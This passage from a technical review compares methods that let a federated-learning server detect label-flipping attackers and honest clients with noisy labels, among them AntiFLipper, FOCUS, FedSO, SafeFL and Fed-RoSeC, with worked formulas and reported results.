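Suppose six of twenty clients form a cluster with an average angle of 40 degrees, and the other fourteen have an average of 80 degrees. The products are $0.3\times40=12$ and $0.7\times80=56$, so the server excludes the six. This rule makes sense if attackers are few and resemble one another, but six clinics that had misread the same guideline could form the same small, tight cluster. The rule also excludes one of the two clusters in every round, even if every label is correct.

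In the LFighter paper's tests on IID CIFAR-10 data, the defence excluded all the attackers and kept all the honest clients, even when half of the 20 clients were attackers. The attackers relabelled dogs as cats, and all the other clients had correct labels.

FoolsGold, an earlier defence by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, relies on similarity alone. It keeps a record of each client's past updates and reduces the influence of clients whose updates point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

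$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for updates in the same direction and −1 for updates in opposite directions. The assumption is that attackers share a goal, while honest clients have varied data.

FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates are very similar, on the assumption that honest clients' updates differ more from one another than attackers' do. The LFighter paper tested it on several datasets, and the results depended heavily on whether that assumption held. FoolsGold did well on film reviews, where honest clients had different texts. On handwritten digits divided evenly among 100 clients, honest updates were so similar that it penalised them and let some attackers through. The attackers then almost always got 7s classified as 1s.

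Similarity between clients' updates may be better evidence of coordination than of error. A mistaken client with unusual errors, like a lone attacker, would have no close match among the other clients and so would keep its influence.

### A profile of normal updates

Comparing updates within one round becomes unreliable when many clients attack at once. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each update with a profile of normal behaviour from earlier rounds. Training starts with 5, 10 or 15 "safe rounds", in which the server assumes that no client is malicious. The server calculates the cosine similarities between the clients' last-layer gradients, sorts the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as benign. The profile consists of the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities in that cluster, averaged over the safe rounds.

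In later rounds, the server accepts client $i$, whose similarity score is $s_i$, only if

$$\frac{|s_i-\mu|}{\sigma}\le z,$$

where $z$ is a fixed threshold. With $\mu=0.80$, $\sigma=0.05$ and $z=2$, for instance, it accepts scores from 0.70 to 0.90. A hospital that joins later with a score of 0.65 stays out, whether it has flipped its labels or treats patients with a rare disease.

The defence protected the attacked class well. In one test on network traffic, with a quarter of the clients malicious and five safe rounds, the model recognised 77% of that class, compared with less than 1% under four other defences. The gap was smaller on pictures of clothing, where the model recognised 92% of the class and the best alternative 89%. Sameera and colleagues measured the accuracy of the shared model but did not report how many honest clients the server excluded. A defence could reject many honest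 clients and still produce an accurate model if the remaining clients had enough data.

In the experiments, attackers arrived only after the profile was complete, but an honest client with poor labels would be present during the safe rounds. If its update fell into the benign cluster, its errors would become part of what the server treats as normal. If the update fell into the other cluster, the server would leave it out of the model despite assuming that no client was malicious in those rounds.

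### Accuracy reports from the clients

The server has no labelled data, so *AntiFLipper* has each client test the shared model on its own labelled examples before training. For each class, the client reports how many examples it holds and how many the model classified correctly.

To allow for clients that merely hold difficult classes, the server pools the reports and estimates the model's accuracy $\hat A_k$ on each class $k$. If client $j$ reports an overall accuracy $a_j$ and a share $\pi_{jk}$ of its examples has label $k$, its residual is

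$$r_j=a_j-\sum_k\pi_{jk}\hat A_k .$$

Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of ships and 60% of birds. A client whose data is 20% ships and 80% birds should report an accuracy of $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6=66\%$. If it does, the residual is zero, even though other clients may report much higher accuracy. If it reports 40%, the residual is −0.26, and the server lowers its trust in the client.

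A second check compares the direction of each client's last-layer update with the median of all the clients' updates. The server flags a client if its trust is very low or its update has an unusual direction, and can exclude the client after six flags. The server never excludes more than 40% of the clients in total.

The main test used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, eight of which swapped their labels in pairs, such as "airplane" with "automobile". With moderately skewed data, the server found all eight and excluded no honest clients. The shared model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 44.2% without a defence. When the attackers flipped only a quarter of their labels, the server still found them all, but excluding them lowered accuracy to 72.1%, from 73.6% without a defence, because it also removed their many correct labels.

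The design trusts clients to report truthfully, and the attackers in the main test did, testing the model on their flipped labels and reporting the poor results. An attacker could instead test the model on its original labels, report a normal score and then train on the flipped ones. *AntiFLipper* proves that a server that reads only the reports cannot detect this lie better than chance while the model has not yet learned from the flipped labels. With moderately skewed data, the check on updates still caught every attacker who lied. Over three runs with severely skewed data, the server found 23 of 24 attackers who reported truthfully but only one of 24 who lied.

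These results are unfavourable for mistaken clients, who cannot fake a good report because they have no correct labels to test the model on. A hospital with swapped codes would report its poor score truthfully, as did the attackers the server caught. With severely skewed data, the server would probably exclude that hospital and keep the attackers who lied.

The reports also reveal how many examples of each class a client has, which may be sensitive. The paper suggests that the server could learn only the pooled counts and each client could compute its own residual. Nobody could then check that residual against the client's counts, so the design would depend even more on honest reporting.

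### False alarms when clients' data differ

Skewed data cause false alarms because the last layer reflects a client's mix of classes as well as its errors. Averaged over all of a client's examples, the bias gradient for class $c$ is

$$\bar p_c-q_c,$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability the model gives to class $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of examples with that label. Early in training, a ten-class model might give every class a probability of 0.1. An honest client that holds only pictures of B then has gradients of +0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. An attacker that holds only pictures of A and labels them all B has the same two gradients. Only the weights could separate the two, because their gradients also depend on the features of the pictures.

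The LFighter paper reports a similar result from a test in which each client had a single digit. Clients that labelled their 7s as 1s produced updates very close to those of honest clients with 1s. Such data required a different clustering method, which treats any client that fits no cluster as potentially bad. This would catch a lone attacker but also an honest client with unusual data.

Researchers often create skewed data by dividing each class among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ produce more skew. In the *AntiFLipper* experiments, the 20 clients held between 1,244 and 4,835 pictures each at $\alpha=1$, and between 143 and 10,704 at $\alpha=0.1$.

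The paper also reports results for LFighter on these data, with 40% of the clients malicious. On IID data, LFighter flagged every attacker and no honest clients. At $\alpha=1$, it flagged 46% of the attackers and 8% of the honest clients. At $\alpha=0.1$, it flagged a larger share of the honest clients (28%) than of the attackers (21%).

These figures come from a paper that proposes a rival method, with only three runs per setting. The attack also swapped the labels of all ten classes, which may disadvantage LFighter because it examines only two. But other methods performed poorly too. FLTrust, which compares updates with one the server computes from a small set of clean examples, flagged 58% of the attackers and 53% of the honest clients at $\alpha=0.1$.

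Without the correction for class mix, accuracy reports did even worse. In tests at $\alpha=0.1$ with no attackers, a server using the uncorrected reports excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients, and the model's accuracy fell to 16%. With the correction, the server excluded none, but the model's accuracy was still lower than under plain averaging with equal weights (54% compared with 58%).

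The correction protects honest clients whose data are unusual, but it can also help lying attackers escape detection, as it did under severe skew. When a few attackers hold most of the examples of a class, their own reports largely determine the accuracy that the server expects for that class, so their scores look normal.

### What group totals reveal under secure aggregation

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot inspect any single client's last layer, but it can still compare groups of clients. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) builds on FedGT, an earlier scheme that places each client in several overlapping groups. The server tests each group's combined model on examples with trusted labels.

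The paper illustrates this with five clients in three groups. The first group contains clients 1, 3 and 4, the second contains 2, 4 and 5, and the third contains 1, 4 and 5. If client 3 is the only attacker, only the first group's model should do badly. If client 1 is the only attacker, the first and third groups' models should. Poor results in all three groups suggest that client 4 is an attacker, but clients 1 and 5 attacking together would have the same effect.

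The server can gather more evidence by changing the groups from round to round. In the scheme that worked best overall, the server compares the groups in pairs. Members of the group that improved the model more gain a point, and members of the other lose one. Clients also lose a point when their group fails to improve the model. Over many rounds, a client that keeps appearing in weak groups ends up with a low score.

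Xhemrishi and colleagues tested this with 15 clients, of which one, three, five or seven were attackers that shifted all their labels by one class. They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that are attackers with the share of attackers that are flagged. With five attackers, catching four and wrongly flagging one honest client gives an F1 score of 0.8. The scheme scored at least 0.97 on IID data, between 0.72 and 0.88 on skewed CIFAR-10 data and between 0.80 and 0.91 on medical images of skin lesions.

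A simpler method that compared individual updates by cosine similarity was perfect on IID data, but with five attackers and skewed CIFAR-10 data it scored 0.57, while the group scheme scored 0.84. A test set with trusted labels was apparently more useful than access to every update.

Changing the groups may weaken privacy. Late in training, a client's model hardly changes between rounds, so the server might combine totals from different groupings to isolate one client's model. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave the design of safer groupings to future work.

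They also used the same scores to rank clients by the quality of their data. No client attacked in that experiment, but every client had random label errors, from about 6% of labels for the first client to 94% for the last. The ranking's correlation with the true order was 0.94 on IID data and 0.68 on the skin images. A low score therefore indicated an attacker in one experiment and poor data in the other. If a federation contained both kinds of client, the server would be unable to tell them apart by their scores.

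### What counts as malicious

Researchers often describe the clients they detect in terms that their evidence doesn't support. Sameera and colleagues describe their defence as a filter for "malicious and low-quality" updates, but it uses a single threshold for both and does not distinguish between them. Every client with wrong labels in their experiments was an attacker, so they did not test the filter on honest low-quality clients.

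Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, count clients with faulty equipment as malicious. Their method, WAFFLE, screens clients before federated training begins. Each client compresses its pictures into a short numerical summary of their textures and patterns. The server passes this summary to a classifier trained on public pictures, some artificially blurred or noisy, and excludes any client classified as malicious.

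The WAFFLE paper calls clients with noisy or blurred pictures "attackers", but it uses these defects because they are "common consequences of real-world faults" such as worn or badly calibrated sensors. It acknowledges that a small amount of noise may be natural and that the boundary needs careful thought. WAFFLE raised no false alarms in a test on text, and the paper concludes that no honest client suffered, but this holds only because an honest client with a broken camera would count as an attacker.

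WAFFLE does not use labels, so a client with sharp pictures would pass even if every label were flipped, and a careful client with a dirty lens might fail. An attacker could also compute its summary from clean pictures, so the design again relies on clients to report truthfully.

The tests of the four recent methods differ in many ways, but none includes both attackers and honest clients with many wrong labels.

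| Method | Data | Malicious clients | Detection errors | Honest clients with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShield (Sameera and colleagues) | Network traffic, clothing, digits; 50 clients, non-IID | 5–25% | Not reported | None |
| *AntiFLipper* | CIFAR-10, 20 clients; MNIST digits, 100 clients; IID and non-IID | 10–40% | At 40% and $\alpha=1$: none missed, no false alarms | None |
| WAFFLE (Licciardi and colleagues) | Three image sets and one text task | 40% or 90% | Images at 90%: no false alarms (wavelet version). Text at 40%: no false alarms, over 40% missed | None |
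| Group scores (Xhemrishi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 and skin lesions; 15 clients, IID and non-IID | 7–47% | F1 score of 0.72–1.00 | Only in a separate test without attackers |

An older method separates malicious clients from honest ones with poor data. Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, simulated 40 clients, up to four of which were "unreliable". These clients trained on only 30% of their data, and half of their pictures were blurred. The server keeps unreliable clients at half weight, because they may have examples of rare classes that no other client has.

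The server first removes clients whose recent updates point the wrong way or lie far from the rest, which is typical of attackers who tamper with the update itself. It then adds up each remaining client's past updates, divides the clients into two clusters and removes the smaller one, treating its members as label flippers. After that, it looks for unreliable clients among those that remain. In runs where 27.5% of the clients were malicious, it had identified all the unreliable ones by the sixth round.

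The unreliable clients in this experiment had poor pictures but correct labels. An honest client that consistently labelled 1s as 7s, as the attackers did, would build up the same kind of history as them. The server would probably remove it with the label flippers, before the search for unreliable clients began.

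## Scores of label quality

A server that holds a reference set of trusted examples can test a client's labels more directly than by comparing updates. A model trained on wrong labels usually does badly on those examples, and when a client's labels are wrong, they usually differ from the predictions of a model trained mostly on correct labels. FOCUS, which Chen and colleagues proposed in the paper where they raised the question of intent, combines both tests in one score.

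### How FOCUS weights a client

Chen and colleagues designed FOCUS for federations of organisations such as hospitals. A round has five steps:

1. Each client $k$ trains the shared model on its own data and returns the result, $M_k$.
2. The server tests $M_k$ on the reference set $D_0$ and records the loss, $LS_k$.
3. The server combines the clients' models into a new shared model, $M$, and sends it out.
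4. Each client tests $M$ on its own labelled data $D_k$ and reports the loss, $LL_k$.
5. The server adds the two losses and uses the sum, $E_k$, to set the client's weight for the next round.

In symbols,

$$LS_k=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_0}\log P(y\mid x;M_k),\qquad LL_k=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\log P(y\mid x;M),\qquad E_k=LS_k+LL_k .$$

A label that the model assigns a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a label assigned 0.1 adds 2.3.

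If both losses are low, the client's labels probably agree with the trusted ones. If both are high, Chen and colleagues conclude that the client probably has noisy labels. They treat a single high loss as weaker evidence. A high $LS_k$ may only mean that the client has too few examples to train a good model, and a high $LL_k$ may mean that other clients' wrong labels have damaged the shared model.

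The server turns the scores into a credibility $C_k$ and then into a weight $W_k$:

$$C_k=1-\frac{e^{\gamma E_k}}{\sum_i e^{\gamma E_i}},\qquad W_k=\frac{n_kC_k}{\sum_i n_iC_i}.$$

Here $n_k$ is the size of the client's dataset, as in federated averaging, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor that the operator chooses.

Suppose three hospitals with equal amounts of data have scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, and $\gamma=1$. Since $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ and $e^{2}\approx7.39$, the exponentials add up to 10.69. The first two hospitals each have a credibility of $1-1.65/10.69=0.85$, and the third has $1-7.39/10.69=0.31$. The three weights are about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.15, whereas federated averaging would give each hospital 0.33.

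The formula works less well against several bad clients because the fractions subtracted from 1 always add up to 1, so bad clients share a fixed penalty. If four of ten equally large clients have the same extremely high score, each loses only a quarter of its credibility. Together they keep 33% of the weight, compared with 40% under federated averaging, and a larger $\gamma$ does not reduce their share further.

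Another problem is that both losses are sums, so they grow with the size of a client's dataset. A hospital with 1,000 scans and an average loss of 0.1 would report a loss of 100, while one with 100 scans and an average loss of 0.5 would report 50. The second hospital would probably get the better score, although the shared model agrees less with its labels. Averaging the losses would avoid this.

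### Activity and tremor data

The first FOCUS experiment used recordings from motion sensors that 14 people wore on the hip during 12 everyday activities. Chen and colleagues split the data into five parts, kept one as the reference set and gave the other four to clients. When all labels were correct, FOCUS and federated averaging were equally accurate. When one client had random labels, FOCUS was 5.82% more accurate. It gave that client much less weight than the other three, whose weights were almost equal. However, the reference set was one of only five parts of the data, and few federations could obtain that many expert labels.

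The second experiment used the tremor recordings from three hospitals. Each of the 99 patients held a smartphone for 15 seconds while its sensors recorded the hand's movement. Two experts agreed on labels for a separate sample, half of which became the reference set and half the test set. FOCUS was 7.24% more accurate than federated averaging, and it gave the lower-tier hospital less weight than the two top-tier ones.

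Chen and colleagues take the low weight as a sign that this hospital's labels were worse. That is plausible, but they report no separate check of the labels. The score also depends on how closely a hospital's patients resemble those in the reference set. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a client with accurate labels can score badly if its data differ, but they do not address this problem.

### Intent and the self-reported loss

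The paper describes the labels in the first experiment as tampered with, while the suspected errors in the second came from less experienced doctors. FOCUS responded in the same way to both, as any score must if it depends only on a client's examples and labels.

The score also depends on honest reporting, because the server cannot check the $LL_k$ that a client reports, just as it cannot check the reported accuracies in *AntiFLipper*. Chen and colleagues consider a client that exaggerates this loss, but an attacker would gain more by understating it. Suppose each loss contributes 1 to the third hospital's score of 2. If the hospital reports an $LL_k$ of zero, its score falls to 1 and its weight rises from 0.15 to 0.27. A client that mislabelled its data by mistake and reported the loss truthfully would keep the weight of 0.15.

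The server could rely on $LS_k$ alone, which it measures itself. A client that labels carefully but has little data might then get a low weight, because its model would do badly on the reference set. An attacker could also keep $LS_k$ low by mislabelling only scans of a kind that the reference set lacks.

### Low loss as a sign of correct labels

Many federations have no trusted labels. Methods for this situation often rely on the low-loss assumption, which is that examples with a low loss probably have correct labels. Networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so examples with wrong labels have a higher loss early in training.

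FedNoRo, a method from 2023, applies the assumption to whole clients. It compares the clients' losses class by class, so that a client is not judged noisy merely because it has many examples of a difficult class (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, *FedSIR*, 2026). The server then fits a Gaussian mixture, which models the losses as coming from two bell-shaped groups, and treats the clients in the higher-loss group as noisy. These clients learn partly from the shared model's predictions and have less influence on aggregation. FedELC, which corrects labels, uses the same test to find noisy clients.

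*FedRG* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that loss is a poor guide to label quality when client data are non-IID. Networks eventually memorise wrong labels, which lowers the loss on those examples. Correctly labelled examples can keep a high loss if they are hard or their class is rare at that client. A filter based on loss may therefore keep memorised errors and discard correct labels for rare diseases.

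Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used ten clients with severely skewed data, and 40% of each client's labels were wrong. The four settings combined symmetric or pair-flip noise with noise matrices that were either shared or specific to each client. FedNoRo was 40–47% accurate and beat federated averaging in only two of the four settings. The comparison puts FedNoRo at a disadvantage, because its first step is meant to identify clean clients and there were none. A mixture with two groups will usually split the clients even if their labels are all equally good or equally bad.

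FedRG uses the pictures as evidence about their labels. The clients first train a network, without labels, to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. Each client then sorts its pictures into clusters by their features, with a background group for pictures that fit no cluster. For each label, the client calculates how the pictures with that label are spread over the clusters. A picture's label is suspect if it rarely occurs in the clusters to which the picture belongs.

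For example, a picture might belong to cluster 1 with probability 0.8, to cluster 2 with probability 0.1 and to the background with probability 0.1. At this client, 90% of the pictures labelled "cat" are in cluster 1 and 10% in cluster 2, while 20% of those labelled "dog" are in cluster 1 and 80% in cluster 2. The score for the label "cat" is $0.8\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.73$, and the score for "dog" is $0.8\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.24$. The client fits a Gaussian mixture to the scores of all its examples to separate likely errors from the rest.

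FedRG reached 60–65% accuracy in the four CIFAR-10 settings, about 4 to 10 percentage points above the best alternative in each. On CIFAR-100, a simple noise-tolerant loss function was competitive with FedRG on some measures.

### Mixed labels and swapped labels

FedSIR also looks for inconsistency between labels and features, but it judges whole clients. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and computes the features of its pictures, which can be thought of as arrows. For each label $c$, it finds the main direction $v_c$ of the arrows with that label. The similarity of two labels is

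$$|v_c\cdot v_{c'}|,$$

which is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. The client sends the server the average similarity over all pairs of labels and the average of its square. The server sorts the clients into two groups with a Gaussian mixture and treats the group with the higher values as noisy.

Wrong labels raise the similarity by moving the main directions of the two classes towards each other. Suppose a client has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and all the cat arrows point one way and all the dog arrows another, 60 degrees apart. With correct labels the similarity is $\cos 60^\circ=0.50$. If the client swaps the labels on 30% of each animal, the similarity rises to 0.82, and at 50% it reaches 1. It then falls to 0.59 at 90% and to 0.50 when all the labels are swapped.

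A client that swaps every label, or shifts every label by one class, therefore looks exactly like a careful one, because the similarities stay the same and only the class names change. FedRG's test has the same weakness, since each client matches clusters to labels on its own. Both tests measure whether a client applies its labels consistently. FOCUS would detect a complete swap, because the reference set fixes what each label means.

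Gholami and colleagues tested FedSIR only with symmetric noise. In one CIFAR-10 setting, three of the ten clients had correct labels and 90% of the labels at the other seven were wrong. FedSIR reached 83.2% accuracy, FedNoRo 81.4% and federated averaging 40.2%. FedNoRo did well here, unlike in the FedRG tests, probably because there were clean clients to find. FedSIR's result also depends on the label correction that follows the test, so accuracy alone does not show how well the test sorts clients.

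*OCT-FedSIR* (Gholami, Ali and colleagues, 2026) measured separately, on three sets of eye scans, how well the server distinguished clean clients from those with wrong labels. The F1 score for finding clean clients was 90–92% with symmetric noise, but fell to 69–75% when the errors were between particular diagnoses, such as a healthy retina and one with drusen (small deposits). The server's main mistake was classifying clients with wrong labels as clean.

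Their revised test balances the classes and adds the highest similarity between any two labels, which can reveal one confused pair that an average over all pairs would hide. It sorted every client correctly in every condition, but no condition had more than 90% wrong labels, so the experiments did not include a complete swap. According to the paper, simulated errors may separate clients more sharply than real ones would.

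### Second opinions from other clients

FedSO, which Peng and colleagues published in November 2026, uses other clients' data to establish what the labels mean. Each client splits its data in half. The federation trains one teacher model on the first halves of all clients' data and another on the second halves. Each teacher then evaluates the labels in the halves it was not trained on, so it cannot have memorised them. Errors peculiar to one client have little effect on the teachers, because other clients make different errors.

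A teacher's prediction is evidence about the picture, and the client still has to decide whether to believe the label. FedSO makes that decision with the client's labelling signature, its mix of classes and its noise matrix, which the client estimates by comparing the teachers' predictions with its own labels. Let $q_c$ be the probability that the teacher gives to class $c$, $m_c$ the teacher's average for that class over many pictures, and $\pi_c$ the share of class $c$ at the client. The trust in a label $j$ is the estimated probability that it is correct:

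$$w=\frac{\dfrac{q_j}{m_j}\,\pi_j\,T(j\mid j)}{\sum_c \dfrac{q_c}{m_c}\,\pi_c\,T(j\mid c)} .$$

Suppose a picture has the label "cat", but the teacher gives "cat" a probability of only 0.1 and "dog" 0.9. There are ten equally common classes, and the client mislabels 40% of its examples. If it writes all its mislabelled dogs as "cat", the trust is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.4}=0.14 .$$

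If the client's errors spread evenly over the nine other classes, it labels only 4.4% of its dogs "cat", and the trust rises to 0.60. If it mislabels dogs only as "frog", the trust is 1, because it never labels a dog "cat". So the same prediction can justify rejecting one client's label and accepting another's.

Peng and colleagues tested each part of the method on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and 40% wrong labels. They counted a label as accepted if its trust was at least 0.5.

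| Basis for judging a label | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher trained on the label | 26.2% | 14.5% |
| The same teacher, with the client's signature | 62.7% | 0.2% |
| Teacher not trained on the label | 2.8% | 44.3% |
| The same teacher, with the client's signature (FedSO) | 7.3% | 8.8% |

The second row supports Wen and colleagues' warning about memorised errors. A teacher that has memorised a wrong label predicts it confidently, and the signature makes the label look even more reliable. Without the signature, a teacher that has not seen the labels rejects almost half of the correct ones, and many of these rejected labels belong to ambiguous pictures.

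In the final stage, FedSO trains a new shared model on all the original labels, weighted by trust. This model reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for FedRG, the best of fifteen alternatives, and 72.8% for federated averaging. Part of the lead came from FedSO's initial training without labels. When Peng and colleagues gave the same initial training to the strongest alternative they retested, FedSO led by 1.6 percentage points.

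The teachers' second opinion is less reliable when many clients share the same errors. Teachers agreed with 4.9% of unseen wrong labels when the errors were simulated, but with 13.0% when the errors came from the human workers who labelled CIFAR-10N. FedSO was still the most accurate method on the CIFAR-10N labels, at 83.5% against 79.5% for the runner-up. A majority of clients making the same mistake, or a similar number of colluding attackers, would presumably mislead the teachers more.

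FedSO also depends on the client's cooperation. The trust values and the signature stay with the client, which applies the weights during its own training. This protects privacy, and an honest client benefits from following the procedure, but a malicious client could set the trust of its false labels to 1. Yiqiang Chen, first author of FOCUS, also co-wrote FedSO, but FedSO does not address the question about intent raised at the end of the FOCUS paper.

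### Rare data and wrong labels

OCT-FedSIR starts from the observation that "an unusual client is not necessarily an unreliable client". A referral centre may see mostly rare diseases and label them all correctly. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, found that such clients have high losses for much of training, just as clients with wrong labels do. Giving high-loss clients more weight to help the model learn rare data therefore also amplifies wrong labels, while giving them less weight neglects the rare data.

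FedPCA adds a second score, the dispersion score, which does not use the client's labels. It measures how far apart the model places different clusters of the client's pictures. A low score suggests that the model cannot easily tell the pictures apart, so we should expect a high loss even if the labels are correct. If the clusters are well separated and the loss is still high, the labels are the more likely cause.

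Each client reports its loss and dispersion score, and the server fits a Gaussian mixture with three groups:

| Group | Loss | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Common data, correct labels | Low | High |
| Rare data, correct labels | High | Low |
| Wrong labels | High for its dispersion | Higher than its loss would suggest |

The server identifies the last group by drawing a line between the centres of the other two and checking which centre lies above and to the right of it. One version of FedPCA drops the data of clients in that group. The other keeps only pictures that the shared model classifies with high confidence and uses the model's labels for them.

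In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Wu and colleagues created rare data by adding visual noise to the pictures of 10% of the 50 clients. They then gave 20% of the clients entirely wrong labels and tested the shared model on both normal and noisy pictures. Accuracy on whichever kind of picture each model handled worse was about 80% for FedPCA, 76% for a combination of FedNoRo with a method for rare data, and 64% for federated averaging. On a set of skin images, FedPCA reached 54%, but the combination did worse than federated averaging, with 29% compared with 38%.

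The FedPCA experiments use noisy images as a convenient stand-in for rare diseases. FedPCA protects the clients that hold these images, but Licciardi and colleagues would count those clients as attackers. The main experiments also put wrong labels only at clients with common data. A specialist clinic with both rare patients and many wrong labels would have a high loss and a low dispersion score, so the server might well treat its labels as correct.

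An attacker could falsify both measurements, because the client computes them. FedPCA multiplies a client's weight by $e^{-qS}$, where $S$ is the dispersion score and $q$ is 3 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. An attacker that understated its score by 0.5 would raise its weight by a factor of $e^{1.5}\approx4.5$, if the server placed it in the group with rare data.

### SafeFL's median rule

The server can avoid this kind of lie by making the measurements itself. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeFL, in which the server makes its own test data without any trusted labels. The server saves the shared model from each of the first rounds (25 for CIFAR-10) and leaves out updates that look suspicious. It then makes 100 artificial examples, adjusting them until training on them moves the model from one saved version towards a later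 one. The examples don't need to look like real pictures, as long as honest and malicious models have different losses on them.

In the simpler version of SafeFL, the server accepts client $i$ in a round only if its loss $l_i$ on the artificial examples satisfies

$$l_i\le\operatorname{median}(l_1,\dots,l_n).$$

The server gives more weight to accepted clients with lower losses. It ignores rejected clients for that round only, because a client that looks malicious in one round may be honest.

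The rule always flags about half the clients in a round. If five careful hospitals have losses of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54, the server flags the last two. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, the rule flags about 50 clients, so even if it catches every attacker, it also flags about 20 of the 70 honest clients. Those 20 are likely to include clients with labelling errors, because wrong labels tend to raise the loss.

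Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the rule flags half the clients and can exclude honest ones with valuable data. They nevertheless report that it classified 94% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10 when nobody attacked, and 89–95% when 30 of the 100 clients did. The rule as printed would classify only about 50% correctly without an attack and at most 80% with one, so the reported figures are weak evidence of how that rule would perform.

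The second version of SafeFL replaces the median with a clustering algorithm and keeps the clients in the largest group of similar losses. It can accept every client when all the losses are close together. On CIFAR-10, it flagged no honest client when nobody attacked. A few mistaken clients with clearly higher losses would still fall outside the largest group, and the server would treat them as malicious.

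## Sorting clients into careful, mistaken and malicious

Like most detection methods, SafeFL sorts clients into two groups, so a mistaken client is placed with either the careful clients or the malicious ones. *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils* (Augello, De Paola and Lo Re, 2026) adds a third group for honest clients with many wrong labels. Its method, Fed-RoSeC, is for phone users who train a malware detector together and label their own apps as malware or benign. An honest user may overlook well-hidden malware, or mistake an app for malware because it keeps crashing. An attacker may want its own malware to pass as benign.

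The attacker in this model can falsify labels but cannot tamper with the updates. It can also run many clients under false identities, known as Sybils.

### How Fed-RoSeC sorts clients

The server has no trusted labels and works only from the models that clients return:

1. All clients train the shared model for some rounds. No client takes a second turn until every other client has had one, and a penalty in the loss keeps each client's model close to the shared one.
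2. The server computes a distance between the latest models of every pair of clients.
3. It replaces each distance with one of three levels. The lowest third of the distances become "low", the next third "medium" and the rest "high".
4. It puts clients with similar rows of levels into the same cluster. For $N$ clients it makes $\sqrt N$ clusters, so 100 clients form ten.
5. It scores each cluster by the average distance between its members and all other clients.
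6. It fits a Gaussian mixture with three groups to the scores. The middle group should contain the mistaken clients, while the careful clients are at one end and the malicious ones at the other.
7. It decides which end is which from the overall spread of the distances.

The distance in step 2 has to allow for clients that last trained in different rounds. Let $w_i$ be the model that client $i$ returned and $u_i$ its update, the difference between $w_i$ and the shared model it started from. Then

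$$d(i,j)=\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert\,\exp\!\left(2\,\frac{w_i-w_j}{\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert}\cdot\frac{u_i-u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert+\lVert u_j\rVert}\right).$$

Suppose two clients start from the same model and return updates of length 1. If the updates point 60 degrees apart, the ordinary distance between the models is 1 and $d$ is 2.7. If they point in opposite directions, the ordinary distance is 2 and $d$ is 14.8. The exponential exaggerates differences in direction, which are typical of flipped labels.

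The score of a cluster $C$ is

$$\Omega_C=\frac{1}{|C|\,(N-|C|)}\sum_{k\in C}\sum_{j\notin C}d(k,j).$$

In a federation of five clients, one member of a two-client cluster might be at distances of 4, 5 and 6 from the three clients outside the cluster, and the other at distances of 5, 6 and 7. The cluster's score is the average of these six distances, $33/6=5.5$.

For step 7, the server calculates the excess kurtosis of all the distances,

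$$\kappa=\frac{\text{average of }(d-\bar d)^4}{\bigl(\text{average of }(d-\bar d)^2\bigr)^2}-3,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and positive when extreme values are more common. If $\kappa$ is negative, the server treats the clusters with low scores as careful. Otherwise it treats those with high scores as careful. Augello and colleagues do not derive this rule. They base it on the observation that honest clients' updates vary more than those of attackers, who all falsify their labels in the same way.

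### The malware experiments

The experiments used Kronodroid, a set of 78,137 Android apps from 2008 to 2020, of which 41,382 are malware. Each app has 200 features, such as the permissions it requests. The clients trained on apps released before 2016, and Augello and colleagues tested the model on later ones because a real detector has to recognise malware that appears after its training.

The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of which trained in each round. Malicious clients flipped every label, while mistaken clients flipped each label with probability $\varepsilon$, which ranged from 0 to 0.9 across experiments. The share of careful clients ranged from 20% to 100%.

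The overall noise $\eta$ is the share of all labels that are wrong. If every client has the same number of apps, 40% of clients are malicious and 30% are mistaken with $\varepsilon=0.5$, then

$$\eta=0.4+0.5\times0.3=0.55 .$$

Other mixtures also give $\eta=0.55$, such as 10% malicious and 50% mistaken clients at $\varepsilon=0.9$. Augello and colleagues plot the main results against $\eta$ and pool mixtures with similar values, so the plots do not show how much the balance between error and attack matters.

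They compared Fed-RoSeC with federated averaging, FoolsGold, which penalises clients that resemble one another, and FedCorr, which corrects labels but has no defence against attackers. At low noise, Fed-RoSeC and FedCorr detected malware about equally well. FedCorr did much worse once more than about 30% of labels were wrong, because it began replacing correct labels with wrong ones. FoolsGold was the weakest method at low and moderate noise, but it matched Fed-RoSeC when 80% of labels were wrong and most clients were coordinated attackers. Over the whole range, Fed-RoSeC was the most reliable of the four.

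None of the other three methods addresses both problems, so outperforming them was a fairly easy test. A harder test compared Fed-RoSeC with a version of itself that knew which clients were careful. That version did better, as expected, so errors in sorting the clients reduced performance somewhat. Augello and colleagues show the clusters for three federations but do not report how often the server put a client in the wrong group.

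### Position on a scale of error

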